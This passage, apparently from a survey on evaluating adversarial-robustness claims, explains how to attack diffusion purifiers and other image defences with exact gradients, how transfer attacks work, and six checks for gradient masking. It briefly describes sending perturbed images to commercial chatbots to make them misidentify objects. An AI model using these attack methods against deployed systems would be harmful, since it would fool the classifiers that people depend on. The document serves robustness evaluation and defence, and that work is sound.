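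Guidance can weaken purification because it steers the result towards the submitted picture, which contains the perturbation. In Lee and Kim's test of GDMP, a guided purifier, robust accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under an attack using surrogate gradients. Without guidance, accuracy under the surrogate-gradient attack rose to 38.44%, but GDMP was less accurate on clean pictures.

**Averaging over the noise** (EOT) is necessary with all of these, because each purification draws new noise. Most tests use 20 draws per step, and Kassis and colleagues use up to 128.

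In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging can fail even with many draws, because gradients from draws with different weaknesses cancel out. Their attack gives more weight to draws that share a weakness. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, it lowered DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD with plain averaging. Kassis and colleagues report that such additions weaken an attack once the gradients are computed correctly, so a tester should also run plain averaging.

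The table shows how much the choice of gradient matters. All figures are for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, under PGD with 20 draws per step and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Gradient | Tested by | Robust accuracy, one purification |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (BPDA) | Lee and Kim | 81.45% |
| Identity (BPDA) | Du and colleagues | 80.39% |
| Adjoint | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| Surrogate chain | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
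| Exact, by checkpointing | Du and colleagues | 43.53% |

The surrogate comes close to the exact gradient. Each team tested a different sample of about 500 pictures, so chance could explain the three-point gap between their results.

### How DiffPure's measured robustness fell

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients and 20 draws. This was about five points above the best adversarially trained model of the same size that used no extra data. Later tests gave much lower figures under some budgets and similar ones under others. The classifiers in this table are again a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

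| Test | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 70.64% | 78.58% | 40.93% |
| Lee and Kim | 46.84% | 79.45% | 38.71% |
| Kang and colleagues | 46.88% | 64.06% | 28.13% |
| Du and colleagues, one purification | 43.53% | 70.00% | 24% |
| Du and colleagues, average of 50 | 41.76% | 77.65% | 22% |

The $\ell_\infty$ result on CIFAR-10 is the best supported, because four teams agree on it to within a few points. The fourth, *ADBM* (2024), used exact gradients to reduce accuracy to 45.83%. It apparently attacked a larger classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29%. The $\ell_2$ claim has held up much better. On ImageNet the drop is large, but Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their 22% has a margin of error of about eight points.

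Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from the choice of attack. When Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack without adjoint gradients on the CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was still 63.60%, so they recommend PGD with averaging for this kind of defence.

The attack by Kang and colleagues adds a second loss, which pushes the pictures in the reverse process away from the corresponding noisy pictures in the forward process. This loss is meant to supply a useful gradient when the classifier's gradient fades on its way through the chain. Their figures need more care, because every robust accuracy they report for this attack on DiffPure is a multiple of 1/64. They therefore probably tested 64 pictures, which would give a margin of error of about 12 points.

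Du and colleagues ran the same attack on 510 pictures and scored the finished examples with new noise. Accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with an average of 50. They think the original test overstated the attack's strength because it counted a picture as broken the first time any purification failed during the attack. Their own attack used no second loss and was about 20 points stronger, so the second loss doesn't seem to help.

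Exact gradients lowered accuracy even more for the 1,500-step energy-based defence from *Stochastic Security*. *Stochastic Security* reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues retrained the defence with smoother activation functions so that they could backpropagate through it. Their version had 49.80% accuracy under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients, both averaged over 50 purifications.

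### One purification or many

DiffPure normally purifies each picture once, so a score from one purification reflects normal use, but that score varies a good deal between runs. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 pictures three times, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50. Average accuracy was also much higher on those pictures than on the full set of 510, so results from a few dozen pictures may be unreliable.

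Wang and colleagues scored DiffPure both by its average accuracy and by the stricter rule that every attempt on a picture must give the correct label. They used CIFAR-10, a budget of 4/255 and ten purifications:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD with averaging | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

The strict rule lowers DiffPure's score on clean pictures by 14 points, because the noise alone sometimes changes the label. A tester who uses this rule should therefore report the score on clean pictures beside the score under attack. Kassis and colleagues report that robustness fell below 17.19% when they scored several purifications and corrected the gradients, and this figure should also be read beside the score on clean pictures.

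Kassis and colleagues also tested a majority vote over several purified copies, which restored part of the robustness. They then defeated the vote with smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together, and reported accuracy near 0%. They limited these perturbations by perceptual similarity, so the result isn't directly comparable with figures for a budget of 8/255.

### Tests of newer purifiers

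Only some tests of newer purifiers use exact gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, but compares it with adversarial training using AutoAttack, which it says tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still uses BPDA, so it may greatly overestimate the robustness of its defence.

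An attack that uses exact gradients can also stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacks purifiers that clean web pages before an AI agent reads them. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, though on only 20 pages.

The paper also raised the budget to 128/255, where accuracy fell to 30% and 35%. At that budget an attacker can turn the whole page grey, so accuracy should drop to the level of guessing. If guessing would be less than 30% accurate, the attack is still missing adversarial examples.

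### Where the remaining robustness comes from

DiffPure keeps about 42% accuracy under the strongest of these $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and researchers disagree about why. The defence may remove the perturbations, or its randomness may protect it, as *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues.

Nie and colleagues compared random denoising steps with deterministic ones, using the same diffusion model. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, robust accuracy was 70.64% with random steps and 39.86% with deterministic ones. They suggested that the lack of randomness made the deterministic version more vulnerable. But better attacks have since reduced the random version's robust accuracy to about 42%, so most of the 31-point gap probably arose because the original attack was too weak against random steps.

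Lee and Kim made a similar comparison with PGD. When the defence added 100 steps of noise, accuracy was 44.77% with random denoising and 37.15% with deterministic denoising. With 200 steps, it was 50.43% with random denoising and 51.29% with deterministic denoising. Random denoising helped at 100 steps but made no clear difference at 200.

In both experiments, the noise added at the start is still random. To separate the two explanations completely, a tester has to fix all the noise and give the attacker the seed, because any robustness that remains must then come from the cleaning. Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, and most of the robustness remained. But the 88% they measured with fresh noise is about twice what remains at 8/255 when the attack uses exact gradients, so their attack may have been too weak to settle the question.

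Averaging over many purifications removes most of the unpredictability. When Du and colleagues averaged 50 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks hardly changed, so unpredictability can't explain much of that accuracy. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, accuracy rose from 70.00% to 77.65%, which suggests that randomness may still help in another way, by smoothing the decision boundary.

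Calling this cleaning "removal" may also be inaccurate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measured how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they mostly weaken or redirect the perturbation and rarely restore the original response. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the models' robustness by compression and geometry as well as randomness.

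Kassis and colleagues reject the removal explanation altogether. They offer a proof that an attack on the whole chain steers the denoiser into producing adversarial images. But the attack doesn't change the denoiser's weights, so the theorem mostly restates that the attack's gradient passes through the denoiser. The theorem explains how an attack can succeed but doesn't predict how often it will.

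### Comparison with adversarial training

The best-supported current figure for DiffPure's robust accuracy is 41.76%, which Du and colleagues measured on 510 CIFAR-10 pictures with exact gradients and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy in the same test was 93.33%. Lee and Kim list an adversarially trained model with the same architecture, by Gowal and colleagues, at 63.38% under AutoAttack and 87.51% on clean pictures. DiffPure is therefore about six points more accurate than that model on clean pictures but more than 20 points less accurate under attack. The adversarially trained model dates from 2021, so a newer one might widen the gap under attack.

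Lee and Kim also proposed a purifier that cleans each picture eight times with increasing noise. On ImageNet, they reported 42.15% robust accuracy, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their table. That lead is doubtful because their ImageNet attack ran for only 20 steps. The same attack left DiffPure with 38.71% robust accuracy, which Du and colleagues later reduced to 22%.

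An adversarially trained classifier doesn't seem to gain robustness from a purifier placed in front of it. Nie and colleagues reported an improvement, again using adjoint gradients. When Lee and Kim repeated the test with direct backpropagation, the purifier lowered a classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.03% to 58.24% with 100 steps of noise and to 52.97% with 200.

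## Testing a hidden defence with transferred examples

A tester who has neither the code nor the weights of a defended system can make adversarial examples on a substitute (an ordinary classifier for the same task) and submit them to the system. This takes one query per picture and needs no scores from the system. But many examples that fool the substitute fail on other models. The success rates below are for the attack, so a higher rate means a weaker defence.

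### Why examples overfit the substitute

Lin and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a network. The pixel changes correspond to the trained weights, the substitute model to the training data, and the hidden model to the test data. An attack that runs for many steps can fit quirks of the substitute that no other network shares, much as a network can memorise its training images.

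Their ImageNet results show the effect. They made every example on Inception-v3 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual white-box budget on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (substitute) | Inception-v4 (hidden) | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 67.1% | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| PGD | 99.5% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 100% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
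| The same, averaged over dimmed copies | 100% | 76.0% | 17.4% |

PGD beats the single-step attack by 32 points on the substitute but does worse than it on both hidden models. Success on the substitute is therefore a poor guide to which attack to use.

The last row averages gradients over altered copies of the picture. With a substitute $f_s$ and transformations $T_1$ to $T_N$, the attack follows

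$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{x'} L\big(f_s(T_i(x')),\,y\big)$$

In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) treat each $f_s(T_i(\cdot))$ as a member of an "implicit ensemble". Averaging over the members tends to cancel out changes that work only when the picture lines up exactly with the substitute's filters. A change that works on all the copies is more likely to exploit something that other networks also use. But the members share all their weights, so they differ less than separately trained networks would.

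The formula is the same as for expectation over transformation (EOT), but the purpose is different. EOT samples transformations from the distribution that a known random defence uses, so there is a correct distribution. In a transfer attack, the transformations stand in for unknown models, and the hidden system may not transform its input at all. The tester can choose transformations only by trying the resulting examples on other, held-out models.

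### Resizing, blurring and dimming

**DIM**, the diverse input method, resizes and pads the picture at random before computing the gradient. It does this with probability $p$, usually 0.5, and otherwise leaves the picture alone:

$$g = \nabla_{x'} L\big(f_s(T(x';p)),\,y\big)$$

DIM uses one transformed copy of the input per step, so the averaging happens over successive steps, helped by momentum. Xie and colleagues had earlier proposed the same transformation as a defence. If the hidden system uses that defence, DIM also works as a rough form of EOT.

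**TIM**, the translation-invariant method, imitates copies shifted by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for each shift would be slow, so TIM assumes that a small shift hardly changes the gradient the network returns. The attack can then compute one gradient, move it by each amount, and add up the results with weights $W$. This is the same as blurring the gradient:

$$g = W * \nabla_{x'} L\big(f_s(x'),\,y\big)$$

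Smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel 7 pixels wide approximates averaging gradients over 49 shifts of the image, but requires computing only one. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the kernel weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 3. The middle value becomes 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1, so the attack brightens the middle pixel along with its neighbours instead of darkening it. The perturbation becomes smoother, which probably helps it survive defences that remove fine detail.

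**SIM**, the scale-invariant method by Lin and colleagues, uses dimmed copies. "Scale" here means brightness, and has nothing to do with logits or zoom. With $m$ copies,

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_{x'} L\big(f_s(x'/2^i),\,y\big)$$

Suppose that the substitute's loss depends on one pixel value as $L(v) = v - 2.5v^3$, plus a constant, and that the pixel is at 0.4. The hidden model's loss has only the first term, so brightening the pixel always helps there, and the cubic term is a peculiarity of the substitute. The substitute's slope is $1 - 7.5v^2$. One SIM step with three copies looks like this:

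| Copy | Pixel value | Slope there | Factor from the chain rule | Gradient for the original pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brightness | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| Quarter | 0.1 | 0.925 | 1/4 | 0.23 |

The average is about 0.13, so SIM brightens the pixel, which is the right direction for attacking the hidden model. An ordinary attack would darken it. Brightening slightly lowers the substitute's loss on the undimmed picture, so SIM gives up some progress on the substitute in exchange for better transfer.

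### Does the loss really stay the same?

Lin and colleagues justify SIM by the finding that average loss stayed flat when they multiplied the pixel values of clean pictures by factors from 0.1 to 1.3. But SIM uses five copies by default, and the dimmest is scaled by 1/16 (0.0625), which is below that range. They also tested only clean pictures, while the attack dims pictures that are already partly adversarial. An average over 1,000 pictures can also hide large changes in individual ones.

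SIM would be useless if its premise, $L(x/2^i) = L(x)$, held exactly for every picture, because both sides would have the same gradient and each dimmed copy would contribute exactly what the original does. SIM can help only because dimming changes the gradient even where it hardly changes the loss. The flat curve is better read as a sign that the network still recognises the dimmed pictures, so their gradients carry useful information.

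Lin and colleagues say they don't know why the loss stays flat, but suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, may be the cause. This seems doubtful, because a finished network normally uses averages fixed during training, which don't adjust to a single dim picture.

A tester can run the same check on the substitute by measuring the loss on partly attacked pictures at each brightness, then drop the copies at any brightness where the loss jumps. The result also depends on how the code stores pixel values. Halving them darkens the picture if they run from 0 to 1, but fades it towards grey if they run from −1 to 1.

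### Mixing, frequencies and moved blocks

Later methods mostly look for transformations that change the gradient more while keeping the picture recognisable.

Admix adds a faint picture $u$ of another class and computes the gradient at $x' + 0.2u$, repeating this with several such pictures.

SSA, the spectrum simulation attack, adds noise $\xi$ to the picture and splits it into coarse and fine patterns with the cosine transform $D$, which JPEG also uses. It then strengthens or weakens each pattern by a random factor $M$ and converts the result back:

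$$T(x') = D^{-1}\big(M \odot D(x' + \xi)\big)$$

BSR, block shuffle and rotation, cuts the picture into blocks, typically two by two, shuffles them and rotates each by up to 24°.

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025) vary the picture's resolution. They blur the picture and keep every other row, every other column, or both, then repeat this on the smallest result and enlarge everything to the original size. With the default three layers (counting the original as one), this gives seven pictures per step.

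*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes the perspective method. The method moves the picture's corners at random, by up to 30% of the width and height, and warps the rest to fit, as if the camera had moved. Some copies of the picture get only simpler changes, such as a shift. Liu and colleagues' method, FRO, combines a perspective tilt with local stretching and shrinking.

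More distortion can make an attack less successful. On one hidden vision transformer, Liang and colleagues achieved a 49.3% success rate with perspective changes but only 23.0% with elastic warping, which can bend the picture in many more ways. Allowing the corners to move by 45% instead of 30% lowered average success on eight models from 82.9% to 78.1%.

### How the methods compare

Papers on these methods use different substitute models, pictures and rival methods, so their figures are hard to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reran more than a hundred attacks in one framework. For the methods here, the adversarial examples were made from 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a ResNet-50 as the substitute, using ten momentum steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The second column gives the average result across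 the seven undefended hidden models. The defences are an adversarially trained model (AT), a denoising network (HGD), randomised smoothing (RS), a purifying network (NRP) and DiffPure.

| Method | Undefended | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 34.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| DIM | 50.9% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| TIM | 31.1% | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
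| SIM | 48.5% | 40.8% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 60.3% | 17.7% |
| Admix | 61.1% | 41.8% | 50.7% | 30.1% | 65.1% | 20.7% |
| SSA | 75.6% | 46.0% | 72.9% | 36.5% | 75.3% | 35.0% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 44.8% | 84.7% | 33.2% | 76.3% | 32.4% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

OPS, from 2025, combines many transformations and also adds random perturbations.

A tester shouldn't choose an attack method by its success on undefended models. TIM did slightly worse than momentum alone on those models, but against DiffPure its success rate was more than double that of momentum alone and nearly as high as BSR's. HGD stopped most examples made with momentum alone, but BSR succeeded against it about as often as against undefended models.

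The AT column needs a correction. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack. Even the weakest untargeted attack in their benchmark scores 38.4% on this model, so most of the 40% or so in that column is probably ordinary error. If the model's error on clean pictures is $e$ and the reported success is $s$, the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack spoils is roughly

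$$\frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

This assumes that pictures the model already gets wrong stay wrong under attack. With $e$ at 38%, BSR's success rate drops from 44.8% to 11% and OPS's from 60.9% to 37%. A tester should submit the clean pictures first and count only those that the hidden system gets right.

The same problem affects a test on commercial chatbots. Liang and colleagues sent 100 perturbed pictures to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL, which newer models have since replaced, and asked each to name the main object. The perspective method combined with another attack succeeded 75% of the time on average. But a model's answer can also differ from the label when the picture is unaltered, and they give no error rate for that case. So the 13-point gap between this combination and the weakest attack they tried, BSR at 62%, is more informative than the 75%.

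### Hidden preprocessing and several substitutes

Lin and colleagues tested transferred examples on defences that alter the input. They made the examples using four undefended substitutes at once, with a budget of 16/255 and no knowledge of the defences.

| Attack | Random resizing and padding | JPEG-based defence | Compression by a neural network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 29.3% | 51.6% | 47.5% | 27.1% |
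| DIM and TIM | 75.3% | 83.5% | 79.1% | 50.3% |
| DIM, TIM and SIM | 91.3% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 71.4% |

The attack in the bottom row also uses look-ahead momentum, so the gain may not come from SIM alone. The result for randomised smoothing doesn't contradict its certificate, because this budget is far larger than the certified radii.

Using more substitute models helped more than using more scaled copies of each image. With Inception-v3 as the only substitute, DIM and TIM succeeded 32.0% of the time on average against three adversarially trained models. Adding SIM and look-ahead momentum raised this to 53.0%. Using four substitutes instead raised it to 79.6%, and doing both raised it to 93.5%.

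A larger substitute isn't necessarily better. In tests by Liu and colleagues, FRO examples made on a ResNet-18 fooled Inception-v3 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.2% for those made on the much deeper ResNet-101. Against one vision transformer, the ResNet-101 examples did better, with a success rate of 71.6% compared with 69.1% for ResNet-18. The version of the substitute's weights also matters, since newer public weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the old ones, according to Wang and colleagues.

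### Unequal numbers of copies

Each copy requires computing one gradient, and more copies usually make the examples transfer better. A method can therefore outperform another simply because it uses more copies. Liang and colleagues list 20 copies per step for BSR and their own method, and 200 for OPS. On the same graphics card, one picture took 0.73 seconds with BSR and 6.31 seconds with OPS.

This makes OPS's lead in the benchmark hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues fix the budget and the number of steps but leave other settings to each method, and they recommend that papers report the computation used. When Liu and colleagues gave every method 21 copies, with Inception-v3 as the substitute, OPS averaged 62.1% over nine defended settings, behind SID, a 2025 method, at 64.9% and FRO at 69.0%. Against DiffPure, OPS reached 31.6%, compared with 88.9% in the benchmark. The two tests used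 different substitutes, so the number of copies may not explain the whole drop.

The multi-scale method has the same advantage over older rivals. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, it averaged 32.8% against seven defences, compared with 13.0% for DIM, but it computed seven gradients per step while DIM computed one. SIM computed five and averaged 22.9%. Guo and colleagues report a smallest average lead of 2.3 points over any rival, but their table shows a lead of 1.2 points over Admix when Inception-v4 was the substitute.

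Giving each method the same number of copies doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. With 20 copies each, SID took 1.22 seconds and BSR took 0.73, and some methods gain more than others from extra copies. Plotting success against computing time for each method is better.

Tuning can also favour the newest method. Liu et al. and Liang et al. chose their settings by measuring success on the same undefended models they used in their main comparisons, but kept rival methods at their published settings. Someone testing a truly hidden system can't tune on it first. The results against defences are less affected, because neither team reports tuning on the defences.

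### Old defences

Many comparisons still use defences that were weak from the start. All seven defences in the multi-scale paper date from 2020 or earlier. Three are networks from 2017 trained with adversarial examples made on other networks, and three more come from a competition that year.

Including these old networks can raise an attack's average success rate considerably. FRO succeeded against the three 2017 networks 89.7% to 96.2% of the time, but only 43.0% of the time against a model trained with PGD examples and 35.8% against randomised smoothing. Its average is 69.0% across all nine settings, but 57.0% without the three networks.

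On the PGD-trained model, the six methods that Liu and colleagues compared all scored between 37.8% and 43.0%, and ordinary error probably accounts for most of that here too. Success against the older networks is therefore weak evidence that an attack would expose a weakness in a well-trained modern defence. If transferred examples fail against such a defence, the tester learns only that these substitutes and transformations were not enough.

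### Secret preprocessing

A defender can try to make any substitute model a poor match for the real one by keeping part of the preprocessing secret. The design may be public, but a secret key sets the details, and the defender trains the classifier with that key. In the 2025 test of Google's file-type classifier Magika, described earlier, this defence moved the stretches of bytes that the model reads, but it failed once the attacker made larger changes.

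One possible reason is that a larger budget lets the attacker cover several keys at once. Suppose a stretch can begin in any of four places, and fooling the model takes 10 changed bytes in the right place. An attacker limited to 10 bytes has to guess the place and succeeds a quarter of the time. With 40 bytes, the attacker can change 10 in each place and doesn't need the key, as long as the changes don't interfere with each other.

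A tester who works with the defender can measure how much the secrecy contributes:

1. Train several versions of the model with different keys, and keep one aside.
2. Make examples on one version and test them on that version and on the one kept aside. The difference is the protection against an attacker with the wrong key.
3. Make new examples by averaging gradients over all the other versions, and test them on the one kept aside.
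4. Repeat this with larger budgets.

If the attack's success rate recovers in step 3, a single perturbation works for most keys, and an attacker who knows the design can train the same versions without stealing anything. Having many possible keys then offers little protection, just as the 12,528 resizing patterns didn't protect the defence by Xie and colleagues.

A key that passes this test still protects the classifier only while it stays secret. Anyone who obtains the model can attack it directly, and replacing the key may require retraining the classifier. An attacker who can send queries may also work out the key, as Sitawarin and colleagues did with ordinary preprocessing. Alternatively, the attacker may ignore the key and run a label-only attack on the whole system.

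## Judging whether a reported robustness figure can be trusted

A reported robust accuracy is only as reliable as the strongest attack used to measure it, and researchers who re-test a published defence often find a stronger attack. The 2018 survey by Athalye and colleagues is good evidence of this because it covered all nine defences at that year's ICLR that claimed to withstand white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the other two were forms of adversarial training. New attacks reduced six of the seven to between 0% and 9% accuracy, when tested without any adversarial training they had been combined with, and the seventh to 55% on MNIST.

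Developers responded by designing adaptive attacks on their own defences. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences whose developers had done this, and got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, so they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The thirteen are not a complete sample, so the result isn't a failure rate, but it shows that a paper's claim to have used an adaptive attack is weak evidence that its robustness figure is correct.

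*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also reports that Carlini and Wagner had earlier evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Carlini co-wrote all three re-tests. Few people seem to re-test defences, so some are probably still considered robust only because nobody has tried to break them.

### Six checks

The second and third checks come from the symptoms of masking that Athalye and colleagues list. A reader can often make the first four checks from a paper's tables but usually needs the code for the last two.

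1. Did the attack go through the whole defence? An attack on the bare classifier shows only how the defence does against someone who doesn't know about it. The paper should explain how the attack gets a gradient through every step, using BPDA or EOT where necessary. It is a bad sign if the strongest attack in the paper appears only in the rows where the attacker ignores the defence.

2. Does accuracy reach zero as the budget grows? Without a limit, an attacker can swap the picture for one of another class, so every classifier should fail. On ten equally common classes, a working attack should leave at most 10% accuracy by 128/255, where it can turn every picture grey. A curve that levels off higher shows that the attack is failing. The undefended model should be on the same plot, and should fall to about zero at an ordinary budget.

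3. Does an attack with less information do better? A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a transfer or query attack wins, the white-box attack is making poor use of the gradients. The same goes for one gradient step that beats many, or for random guessing. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If one allowed picture in a thousand fools the model, this finds about a hundred of them, and a gradient attack should have found one too.

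4. Does accuracy keep falling with more steps or samples? If it is still falling at the largest setting, the reported figure is too high. A flat curve is weaker evidence the other way, because a bad attack can also level off.

5. Does accuracy change when the attack multiplies the logits by a constant? The predictions stay the same, so any change comes from the attack, and the lowest figure is the one that counts. GAIRAT lost ten points this way. Running a margin or DLR attack beside cross-entropy catches most such cases.

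6. Can the attack solve a problem with a known answer? Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a test that retrains the classifier's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The tester then runs the paper's original attack, and every failure is the attack's fault. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how much this can reveal.

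### What AutoAttack covers

Many papers report a single AutoAttack figure, but AutoAttack has two versions. The standard version, for deterministic models, runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, targeted FAB and Square Attack. It already includes some of the checks, because rescaling the logits doesn't affect DLR or FAB, and Square Attack doesn't need gradients.

The random version of AutoAttack runs only two attacks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Auto-PGD with DLR, and averages each gradient over several draws, usually 20. It leaves out FAB and Square Attack, so every attack it runs depends on gradients, even though random defences are the most likely to make gradients unreliable. It hardly lowered the accuracy of Sitawarin and colleagues' Imagenette defence, but an attack built for that defence reduced the accuracy to 6%.

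Neither version adapts to the defence. If a preprocessing step has no gradient, the tester has to supply a stand-in, or the gradient attacks will do nothing. A reader should find out which version a paper used, how many draws it averaged, and whether the developers ran Square Attack separately.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to match or beat the best adversarially trained models without any adversarial training. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%.

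The defence makes copies of a picture 32 pixels wide at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour, all at random. It then enlarges the copies to full size and stacks them into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three.

The defence also takes predictions from several layers inside the network, because an attack that makes the final layer answer "car" may leave earlier layers answering "dog". It combines them with a rule called CrossMax. If $z_{l,c}$ is the logit that layer $l$ gives to class $c$, the rule is

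$$a_{l,c} = z_{l,c} - \max_{j} z_{l,j}, \qquad b_{l,c} = a_{l,c} - \max_{m} a_{m,c}$$

The final score for class $c$ is the $k$-th highest $b_{l,c}$ over the layers, with $k = 3$ in the released code. This stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result, but it also spoils the gradient. Here is a case with three layers, two classes and $k = 2$:

| Layer | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat after CrossMax's subtractions | Dog after CrossMax's subtractions |
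|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The second-highest values are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is "cat". Cat's 0 is a number minus itself, so its gradient is zero. Dog's −1 comes entirely from layer 1. The attack therefore gets no information about the other two layers, and the layer that supplies the gradient can change from one step to the next. If the defence averaged the logits, all three layers would contribute.

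Besides the AutoAttack figures, Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave another argument for robustness. When they optimised a picture so that the model would classify it as a given class, the changes resembled that class to a human eye instead of looking like noise. They propose that a model whose adversarial perturbations usually look interpretable will also be robust.

Zhang and colleagues took this seriously. Robust models often have interpretable gradients, and an unlimited attack that can draw a cat from a blank image has clearly found a useful direction. The defence therefore seemed to pass the second check.

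It failed other tests. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Fixing the random draws removed most of them, and averaging over many draws left small spikes on a steady large-scale slope. That explains how an attack can succeed when the perturbation size is unlimited and still get stuck when it is limited to 8/255. On the problem with a known answer, the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

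They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each stage, measured on 100 images per dataset. In the PGD rows, each stage adds to the one above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + made on a copy that averages the logits | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
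| + more steps and draws, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Separate Auto-PGD attack | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Better of the last two for each picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because it took more steps. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from transferring attacks made on a copy of the model without CrossMax. The third check applies here too, since attacking a slightly altered model worked better than attacking the real one. Using more draws per step helped up to about 100, which is five times the usual setting in AutoAttack's random version.

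The Auto-PGD attack also used the averaging copy and 100 draws. It ran for 1,000 steps, starting with three times the allowed perturbation limit, then reducing this to twice the limit and finally to the limit itself. The wider start helps the attack find a promising direction, and the final perturbation still stays within the limit.

Zhang and colleagues report that AutoAttack's success rate on CIFAR-100 reaches only 52%, while their attack's is more than 85%. Both rates include the 36% of images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Among the images it classifies correctly without an attack, AutoAttack caused errors on a quarter and the new attack on almost four-fifths, so the gap between the attacks is wider than the reported rates suggest.

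The 10.9% figure was measured on 100 pictures, so its margin of error is about six points. The attack also targeted models trained with the public code, which score 61.8% under AutoAttack before this attack. The larger models behind the 72% claim were not public, so we don't know exactly how far their score would fall, though they use the same design.

People may still quote the much lower figures from an earlier version of the re-evaluation. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) reported 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Its code ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could grow to ten times the limit. Fort found the bug. The corrected PGD attack saves its final images, and a separate script tests them against the original defence and data. Any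 paper that claims to have broken a defence should do the same.

### Three defences from 2025 and 2026

*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) fails the first check. It defends vision transformers that save computation by dropping unimportant parts of the picture. The DeSparsify attack makes such a model keep nearly every part, which wastes computing power without necessarily changing the label. MOAT randomly resizes the picture, applies a median filter and compresses it as a JPEG.

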